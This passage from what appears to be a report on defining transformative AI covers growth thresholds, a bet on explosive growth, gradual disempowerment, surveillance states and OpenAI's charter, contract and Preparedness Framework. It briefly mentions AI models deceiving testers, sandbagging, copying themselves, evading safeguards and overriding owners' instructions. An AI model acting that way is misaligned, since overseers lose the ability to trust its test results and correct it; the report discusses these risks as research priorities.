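where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the amounts of each. Start with 0.5 of each, so that *Y* = 1. Now suppose AI makes office work unlimited and free. The first term vanishes and *Y* rises to 2, but no further. If every office worker then retrained and physical work doubled, *Y* would reach 4.

A doubling of output adds about 3.5 percent a year if it takes 20 years and about 15 percent a year if it takes five. The same AI could therefore pass or fail a growth test depending on how quickly people put it to use, even if its eventual effect on output were the same.

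In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This AI need not be more capable than the AI in the rapid scenario. The main difference is that Korinek and colleagues assume businesses are using it by 2030. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, and they attach no probability to the extreme scenario.

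The economists may also be too cautious. They were extrapolating from technologies that still needed people to run them, and past bottlenecks may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI and robots can also do the remaining jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues review, put roughly even odds on explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Sceptics can answer that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

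Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If so, evidence about how firms adopt AI, and what slows them down, would do more to settle the disagreement than another capability benchmark, which would not help much.

### A bet on explosive growth

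The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll disagree about whether AI will cause explosive growth, but they have agreed on a test for it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet they agreed to on the social network X in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. Otherwise Moll's side wins.

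The comparison with a peak excludes rebounds from recessions. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and recovers to 103 a year later. It has grown 17 percent in a year but is only 3 percent above its earlier peak, so the growth wouldn't count.

Under another clause, only human beings count as people. Otherwise, if official statistics ever included AI workers in the population, output per head could plummet while every human became rich. The terms also specify the exact data series. If the result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet.

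MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these 4-to-1 odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average if its probability *p* satisfies 4*p* = 1 − *p*, which makes *p* 20 percent. The bets suggest that one side thought fast growth was more likely than that and the other thought it was less likely, so 20 percent is not quite a forecast. Extra money may also be worth less to the winner in a world that has already become very rich, or in one where something has gone very wrong. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

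Despite its title, the bet doesn't require AI to have caused the growth. MacAskill could also win the bet in a year that fell well short of the tournament's definition. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so American growth of 15 percent would add only about 4 percentage points to world growth.

### What AI has added to output so far

AI is already raising US output without doing much of anyone's work. Furman reached the 0.3 percent estimate cited earlier by running the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was above its old trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. GDP measures domestic production, so an imported chip is added as investment and subtracted as an import. The remaining contribution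 to GDP comes from American construction and equipment, and from the further spending they generate.

Furman's higher figure adds the spending that the stock market boom encourages. Both figures come from extra demand and include no productivity gain from using AI. Companies would have produced much the same effect if they had suddenly decided to build something else on a large scale. Furman warns that this is only one model and that the gains could reverse, cutting growth by about half a percentage point in the first year if the boom ended and AI share prices fell.

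A growth figure can therefore reflect enthusiasm for AI as well as work done by AI. That enthusiasm probably wouldn't be enough to meet a 15 percent test. In Furman's simulation, output is only about 0.7 percent higher by the end of 2028 even if data centre spending keeps rising by another half a percent of GDP every year. The problem matters more for anyone looking for early signs of transformative AI. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in US productivity, the most obvious candidate, probably has causes older than generative AI.

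### Jobs, wealth and adoption

People who define transformative AI by its economic effects tend to worry about harms that come with wide use. If millions of people lose their wages, research on who gets the income instead, who owns the systems, and how fast firms will adopt them looks urgent. For example, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* defines the technology as able to automate all labour, and surveys ways of sharing out income when AI is only a tool, when it automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them.

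Such research would have much to study in the rapid scenario, even though forecast growth is modest. The median economist expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, equivalent to 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of the nation's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

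Karger and colleagues then asked about six policies: retraining, better unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee, a tax on computing power and a large federal programme to speed up AI. Nearly 72 percent of economists supported retraining, but only 14 percent supported a job guarantee, compared with a majority of the public. None of the six policies involved testing AI systems or making them safe. That is reasonable in a survey about the economy, but it shows how people who define AI's importance in economic terms can leave out technical safety without ever deciding against it.

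*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. This growth must be at least three to five times its historical average. It averaged about 2 percent a year in the US after the Second World War, which would put the threshold at roughly 6 to 10 percent, though a different baseline period would change that range.

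Their agenda has nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information, safety, well-being and the transition itself. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the questions under each, including whether one AI system will dominate or many will compete (decision-making power) and how to prepare for sudden mass unemployment (the transition).

The questions about safety and alignment are economic ones, about how safety's costs compare with its benefits and what would give companies a reason to pay for it. Answers would help explain why a laboratory might release a badly tested model, but not how to find out whether the model was deceiving its testers. In this report's terms, this is mostly research on structural risk. Misuse gets even less attention, mainly through a question about cyber warfare.

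Economists have since made a public appeal for this kind of work. Nearly 1,800 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, endorsed a joint statement warning of a transformation larger and much faster than the industrial revolution (Forbes, 2026). Its example of a risk is large-scale job displacement. Economists might have named job losses under any definition, since many of them study jobs.

### Growth from automated research

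An economic definition can lead back to technical alignment as a research priority if the growth comes from AI doing research. When AI takes over existing work, output rises once. In the example of free office work, total output stops at two or four times its old level, and further growth needs new ideas. Aghion and Bunel, whose estimates Karger and colleagues review, similarly expect productivity gains from AI to fade unless AI also automates producing ideas.

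If AI automated research, including research on AI itself, each generation of systems would help design the next faster than people could check the work. A hidden flaw in one system's goals could pass to its successors, and people would have less and less chance of catching it. Someone who expects economic growth to happen this way has the same reasons to fund alignment as someone who starts from the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone.

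Whether automated AI research would produce explosive growth is disputed. Davidson worked out the conditions for this in 2026, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes them as demanding. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research must still wait for physical work such as running experiments. They regard this as a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

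Growth in that scenario still reaches 15 percent, and nearly all of it comes from AI taking over ordinary cognitive work. A single year above the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that AI was improving itself, though ten such years in a row would be much stronger. Researchers who care about alignment would learn more from the source of the growth than from its size.

Poor alignment is also one of the bottlenecks to growth, because businesses won't hand important work to software they can't trust, such as a bank's accounts. Economists have begun to treat the pace of adoption as something society can choose. Jones has analysed how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption can be best when the harms are uncertain and adopters don't bear all of them.

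### Radical change without fast growth

The main objection to growth thresholds is that AI could change the world radically while growth stayed flat. A government might use AI to watch every citizen and make itself impossible to remove. GDP would include spending on the cameras and servers, but not the loss of freedom. An AI tutor or doctor that millions of people use at home for free would also add little to GDP, which mostly leaves out what people do for themselves without payment.

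Even at the historical world average of 3.5 percent a year, the economy would become about 30 times larger in a century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that an economy that size couldn't simply be a bigger version of the present one, because there aren't enough of the resources we now use.

A test based on growth in any single year can rank outcomes in the wrong order. An economy that grew by 15 percent in one year and 2.5 percent in every other year would pass, and would end up about 12 percent larger than if it had grown by 2.5 percent every year. The economy in the rapid scenario would never pass, yet the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that it would be 25 percent larger by 2050 than economists expect when they don't assume that scenario.

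Cotra anticipated part of the objection by assuming that the software is used wherever it would be profitable. AI could then still count as transformative even if a ban or cautious managers kept it from being used. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown if everyone had used the software, so this version can't be used to settle a bet. It also doesn't help with the surveillance state, where the AI is already in full use.

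A better reply is that a growth rate is only a measurable stand-in for transformative AI. Cotra allowed that AI could be transformative without GDP growing this fast. Very fast growth would then be enough to show that something enormous had happened, but its absence would show little. This position is sensible but hard to stick to. Once forecasters have published a date for 15 percent growth, readers tend to assume that nothing drastic will happen before then. For safety research this would be a serious mistake, since growth figures come out only after companies have put the systems to work throughout the economy. The official figure for the last quarter of the MacAskill bet, for instance, is due in early 2034.

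A fair argument for thresholds is that vaguer definitions let everyone claim to have been right. A threshold will settle Moll and MacAskill's bet, but it won't necessarily show whether the world was transformed. Some respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure after changes on that scale.

Adding other measures would help with some of these cases. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and the wealth forecast in the rapid scenario is alarming even though the growth forecast is not. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes tracking health, agency, security, relationships and the resilience of institutions separately. These measures would detect the surveillance state, but they would be much harder to bet on because people would have to agree on how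 to measure agency and how large a loss of it counts.

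## Definitions based on disruption to society

People who define transformative AI by its disruption of society want to include cases that don't show up in growth figures, such as a surveillance state. The best-known definition of this kind is by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford. His *AI Governance* (2018) defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A radical change in any one of the three is enough, so an AI system that cured most diseases would qualify, and so would one that let a small group rule a country unopposed.

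Dafoe gives no figure for "radical" but explains the choice of scale. Some writers used "transformative" for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and others for the ordinary reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe settled on something in between, partly because great changes can start small. Few people would have thought the first domesticated plants or steam engines revolutionary. Dafoe admits that a wider definition may draw attention away from the most important effects. The scale has also increased since 2018, when Dafoe compared the possible changes to the nuclear revolution "or even the industrial revolution". Dafoe (2022) describes changes that could be greater than either.

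Because the definition includes "power", it covers political dangers. Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian governments that AI makes very hard to dislodge, war between great powers, superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value to keep up. Technical alignment directly addresses only the third, which Dafoe thinks is more likely if laboratories and countries are racing. Most of the agenda therefore concerns domestic politics, international security and institutions. But Dafoe was setting out a research programme for governance scholars, who would probably have studied those subjects under any definition.

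### Three levels and a test of irreversibility

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found "radical" ambiguous and proposed a replacement in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. Their core test is whether a change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity passes because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and trying to abolish it would probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons pass because the knowledge of how to build them can't be erased.

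Changes that pass the test can differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time). These two dimensions give three levels.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical analogue | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance, drone swarms |
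| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people control by talking to them, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | As above, but extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together replace most current jobs |

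Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI matches only the bottom row. The middle row has the plain name but covers much smaller changes, so two people can agree that "transformative AI" is near and mean very different things. (Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale also grades inventions by how much they disrupt society.)

Irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. One of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of a locked-in technology is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878. Better layouts probably exist, but almost nobody will switch. A definition of transformative AI that included changes this minor would be of little use for planning safety research, so it has to depend largely on how broad and extreme a change is.

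The test also excludes racial and gender bias in AI systems, which many people consider important. The paper argues in a footnote that these problems are reversible to a significant degree because humanity has made much progress on them over the past century. That is reasonable for a single system. For example, a bank that discovers its loan model marks down applicants from one district can withdraw the model the same day.

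Treating bias as reversible is less convincing when many institutions rely on similar systems. Suppose most large employers screen applicants with a model that underrates women returning from maternity leave. The women get fewer jobs, their work histories become thinner, and the next model, trained on those histories, rates them as weaker candidates. Repairing the model ten years later would not give them back their careers. The paper also suggests that the effects of colonialism may have been locked in for many nations, which is hard to reconcile with treating racial bias as reversible. A better rule would exclude only bias that goes away when somebody fixes the software.

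### Risks with no single culprit

Researchers often sort the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this draws attention to the last step before the harm: the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. The remedies then tend to be better engineers, tighter limits on access, and punishment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

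Their historical example is the railway. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. On this account, the railways contributed to the war even though the trains worked and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how a technology could contribute to a war in this way but doesn't prove that railways did.

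AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country deters attack by keeping some missiles where an enemy can't find them. If AI made submarines and mobile launchers much easier to track, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same danger in cyberspace, where stronger offensive tools would give countries more reason to break into one another's networks in advance.

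Structure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

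The Uber case shows how hard it is to separate structural risk from other kinds. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have prevented the death, so on a strict definition this was an accident with structural causes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented in the forum thread *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, which hardly fits Uber. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, concedes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It seems safer to ask about structural causes for every risk than to treat structural risk as a separate category.

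Asking about structural risks changes who should do the research. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want engineers to be joined by social scientists and historians, who study how wars and segregation can come about without everyone, or sometimes anyone, intending them. They also want work on shared norms, which require agreement on the problem, a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, a way to monitor compliance and a credible punishment for violations. Not every laboratory considers this its job. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, leaves out structural risks.

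### Gradual disempowerment

The most detailed account of a structural catastrophe comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It needs no sudden leap in ability and no AI that plots against anyone. The mechanism runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.
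2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in these roles. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt it, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind.
3. People lose their leverage. A strike achieves little if the company can run without the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states that live on oil.
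4. Losses in one area weaken the defences in others. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
5. Eventually people can't change course. They may still be comfortable and still hold elections, but the important decisions no longer depend on them. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

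Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income could make up for the lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people's livelihoods would then depend on politics. Citizens would rely on the state for income at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

Perfectly aligned systems would not prevent people from losing influence, if alignment means doing what developers and users intend. Suppose a retailer asks its AI to cut costs, and it replaces the warehouse planners. A finance ministry asks its AI to protect revenue, and it recommends lenient treatment of the companies that now pay most of the tax. A member of parliament asks for a summary of a 3,000-page bill that another AI drafted, and gets an accurate one. Each system has done its job well, but the planners, ordinary taxpayers and the member of parliament all have slightly less influence than before.

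A well-aligned AI might warn its users where this was heading, but a retailer who heeded the warning would still lose business to one who didn't. An AI that put humanity's long-term interests above its owner's instructions might hold back, but few companies would buy it, and people would have to trust its judgment about what those interests were.

The research Kulveit and colleagues propose therefore looks unlike most alignment work. They want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour or capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They suggest rules that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also call for basic research on aligning a whole civilisation of people and machines. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible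 plan, and that limits on AI's influence will probably serve mostly as stopgaps because getting round them is so profitable.

The last step is the weakest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback in such scenarios always makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, people have often resisted new technologies or redirected them. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and trends that reverse. The mere expectation of very advanced AI could also set off major conflict before the AI arrives.

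Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on each system spread to the others and make resistance harder. This explains why late resistance would fail, but not why people would wait that long instead of resisting while they still had votes, wages and the ability to strike. Jedlička, on the other hand, offers historical parallels but no estimate of how likely a successful revolt is, and a violent reaction could itself be a disaster. The argument supports funding research on how people respond to AI, but it doesn't show that they will respond well.

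### AI as normal technology

People who look at society as a whole don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also start from institutions and incentives, but they expect slow change that people can steer. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity, which is also Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example for the middle level of transformation, so someone who calls AI "normal" may be predicting the same thing as someone who calls it "transformative".

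Narayanan and Kapoor separate new AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Electricity, for example, was slow to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Those figures are now old, and AI has since progressed rapidly in mathematics. That progress doesn't directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's account, though, because a proof can be finished without any hospital or factory changing how it works.

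On this view, the most important dangers are inequality, job losses in particular occupations, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and other harms that arise when people use AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They complain that safety researchers concentrate on harmful capabilities and know strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI.

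"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks whatever their source, over nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few actors. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is meant for marketing or fraud, so the paper favors putting more effort into email filters and secure browsers than into training models to refuse. It acknowledges that releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control if it isn't.

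In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but not their relative calm about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their arguments about jobs and misuse were separate. An attacker can cause harm without the reorganisation that slows companies' adoption of AI. Protection against misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the US government has a poor record on the patient work that resilience requires.

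This clarification matters for research priorities. A person can expect decades of ordinary growth and still think that work on misuse is urgent.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether competition rewards or punishes human control. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, because businesses won't trust important work to unreliable systems. They are most persuasive about harms that people can trace. They observe that a car maker suffers at once when its product fails, whereas the harm done by a social media feed is hard to show, and regulators have been slow to act on it. A gradual loss of influence would be much more like the social media case, which gives some reason to worry that markets and regulators would handle disempowerment badly.

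### A cheap surveillance state

Suppose a government wants to follow the calls, messages and movements of 20 million adults. If one officer can track 200 people, it needs 100,000 officers. It has to pay and trust them all, and many will have friends or cousins among the people they watch. Now suppose that ordinary speech recognition, face recognition and language models can do the monitoring and send a short list of likely troublemakers to a few hundred officials each morning. The opposition can no longer organise a protest without the police knowing beforehand, and the government never loses power again.

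None of this requires general intelligence. The systems transcribe, match faces and summarise, and could be poor at everything else. They would be far from AGI and from automating AI research. Like growth thresholds, measures of how much work AI has taken over would miss this case, because the government never employed 100,000 officers to do the surveillance.

Dafoe's definition easily covers surveillance, since the change in power is radical. An undated set of his conference slides lists surveillance and control among the extreme challenges from near-term AI. Karnofsky's detailed definition could also include surveillance, but only if it drove a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place surveillance at the narrow level, but say it would belong higher if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. The level then depends on what a government does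 with the technology, which they say is more a matter of politics than of technical progress.

Whether a change is irreversible depends on who is counted as able to reverse it. The ruler of the surveillance state has the knowledge and resources to dismantle it tomorrow but doesn't want to. If "any motivated group" includes the ruler, the surveillance state doesn't count as irreversible. It would make more sense to ask whether the people harmed could reverse it. They could at first, while elections still worked and police officers could still refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed human agents, who may disobey or let the government fall. The danger comes when the government can do without these agents, which could happen some time after it installs the cameras.

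This case would give alignment researchers little to do, since the software obeys its user. It is partly misuse, because someone intends the harm, but a developer's refusal to help would offer limited protection against a state that can run its own copy of an openly available model. Researchers could more usefully study what data a government may obtain, how many people must take part in an arrest, and who can inspect the system. The law on these questions often has gaps. The policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out in an interview with Yascha Mounk that the US government generally can't wiretap a citizen without a warrant, but can often acquire data that it isn't allowed to collect directly.

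In another version of the case, nobody plans to misuse the software at first. One ministry buys it to catch burglars, another to find tax cheats and a third to spot terrorists, and it works for all three. Crime falls and voters approve. Some years later, a new government inherits the combined system and finds that it could use the system to stay in office. Preventing that would take work on institutions well before anyone had bad intentions.

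### Confirmation that comes too late

A common complaint about societal-disruption definitions, including Karnofsky's short one, is that nobody can confirm the disruption until it is over. Referring to what AI "could" do or has the "potential" to do is meant to avoid this problem, but it lets in almost anything, because a forecaster can never be shown to be wrong about potential. People are also bad at recognising what they have in front of them. Dafoe mentions that Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew two years later.

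Early indicators partly solve this problem. A researcher can measure the share of a government's revenue that comes from AI companies without waiting to see whether democracy survives. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such measures often have no outside reference point, and that nobody yet knows where the tipping points are. A rise in that share from 10 to 30 percent, for example, might be harmless or might be the last chance to act.

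It may be easier to measure how hard it would be to stop using AI than to predict the future of society. A tax office could run for a week each year without its AI and report what went wrong. If the staff coped, the change would still be reversible. If refunds stopped and nobody remembered how to calculate them, the office would find out while it could still hire people. Such a drill would miss political obstacles, such as a minister who refuses to give up the system.

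Waiting for proof makes least sense when a change can't be undone. But the risk of irreversible change doesn't justify every precaution, since emergency powers over AI could also become permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger justification when a policy restricts people before any harm has occurred, especially if a less restrictive policy would work. Measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as monitoring how people use AI, are easier to defend on weak evidence.

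### A definition that lets everything in

The other complaint is that defining transformative AI as AI that radically changes welfare, wealth or power is too broad to help researchers set priorities. Unemployment, nuclear instability, monopolies, surveillance and misaligned superintelligence all qualify. In his agenda, Dafoe warns readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritise.

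Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels can rank technologies in the wrong order for safety. Nuclear weapons are at the lowest level because they mainly affect one domain, and electricity is above them. Someone deciding in 1945 which of the two needed more safety research would surely have chosen nuclear weapons. The ranking comes out this way because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for convenience, treat breadth and extremity as rising together. They acknowledge that there may be exceptions, and nuclear weapons are a major one because they are a narrow technology that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

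Defenders of a societal definition can reply that it only determines which research questions are eligible, and that ranking them is a separate task. Dafoe tells researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable, neglected and suited to their skills. This reply is fair, but it means that a societal definition helps structural research less than its supporters might hope. A surveillance state and a misaligned superintelligence both qualify, and a funder with money for only one of them still has to decide which is more likely, which is worse and which a few good researchers could do something about.

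## What AI companies' charters and safety plans define and what they study

AI companies face much the same choice as that funder, and the leading ones have made it publicly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described the advanced AI they expect to build and, usually in a different document, the dangers they plan to work on. The descriptions generally explain less of the plans than one might expect. The wording that changed what people did is usually more specific, such as the threshold for a particular danger or the definition of a particular risk.

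### OpenAI's Charter

The definition of AGI by "most economically valuable work" comes from the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018. Someone who had read only that phrase might expect a company preoccupied with jobs and wages. The pledges that follow are mostly about other things:

- OpenAI will do "the research required to make AGI safe" and encourage other developers to adopt it.
- It will use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".
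- If a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping.
- It expects to publish less of its research over time, but to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards.

OpenAI's charter covers alignment, misuse and structural risk, and little of this depends on how it defines AGI. Every pledge would still make sense if the definition referred to Bostrom's superintelligence instead of economically valuable work. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because the company thought that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment is also a research priority, and probably the most expensive one.

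OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it depends on the definition of AGI, because the definition affects when the promise takes effect. OpenAI's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Somebody would have to estimate the odds that a rival will soon build a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI offered no way to measure those odds and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also covers only a rival that gets close "before we do", so OpenAI could arguably release itself by announcing that it had already built AGI.

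### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Lawyers need a more precise definition of AGI than a mission statement provides. For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its main investors, had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over time. In 2019, OpenAI said only that it would license its "pre-AGI technologies". The Information later reported that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

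Earning $100 billion in profit is a poor test of whether a system meets the Charter's definition, even though both concern economic value. Two hundred million people paying $20 a month bring in $48 billion a year, so a popular assistant with low running costs could earn $100 billion in profit within several years without outperforming humans at most jobs. A system that could do most jobs might earn much less if rivals sold similar systems and drove prices down.

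In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration mattered less by then, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. But verified AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is presumably why they wanted outsiders to decide.

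The panel's role lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

The terms OpenAI published did not assign safety research to anyone. The closest is a note that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails". So this definition had large consequences for money and intellectual property but no visible effect on what safety researchers studied. Because the definition was vague, the two companies eventually made sure that nothing depended on it.

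### New principles and old risk categories

A day before OpenAI announced those terms, its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but this time he does not define AGI. He mainly contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread among people. He promises to resist the concentration of power and wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions.

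Another principle is resilience, because Altman argues that no laboratory can secure a good future alone. For example, he says that if models make it easier to create a new pathogen, society will need defences against any pathogen. He also says that as models get better at hacking, people should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Altman adds that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that it must "continue to do great work on technical alignment".

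This is much closer to Dafoe's language of welfare, wealth and power than to the Charter's, and it seems to call for more research on institutions and society's defences. However, much of Altman's proposal about power is to give as many people as possible access to AI, which a company that sells AI would want to do anyway. Wide access also makes misuse harder to prevent, and Altman accepts that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of users' freedom for resilience. He does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival. Instead, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on serious problems before going further.

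In June, OpenAI (2026) turned the principles into a policy agenda. The company asks the US government to evaluate the most capable models and to monitor progress towards AI that improves itself. It also supports protections for teenagers and is open to portable benefits and public wealth funds for workers. Most of this is work for legislators, though OpenAI publishes data on how workers and employers use its tools.

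If such statements determined OpenAI's safety research, the research should have changed when they did. The best place to check is the plan it uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that plan, covers only severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

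1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the risk.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale above.
4. **Net new:** the same people could not have done it, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

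Three abilities meet OpenAI's criteria: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies five that do not yet meet them, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and "sandbagging". A model sandbags when it performs differently in a test than it would in real use.

AGI appears in the mission statement at the top of the plan but plays no part in the criteria, which exclude many risks however AGI is defined. The cheap surveillance state described earlier has a plausible route, and watching 20 million adults with a few hundred officials would be new at that cost. But it fails on measurability, because ordinary transcription and face recognition are enough to build it, so no test of a single model would track the risk closely. It probably fails on severity too, since a government that can never lose power need not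 kill thousands of people or damage the economy. Gradual disempowerment would also fail on measurability, since it comes from thousands of organisations using models that each pass their tests.

The framework's categories also changed while the Charter's definition stayed the same, which suggests that the definition did not drive them. The framework's first version, in 2023, tracked persuasion and treated self-improvement as part of a wider category called model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion and gave self-improvement its own category because it saw a distinct risk that needed separate tests. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

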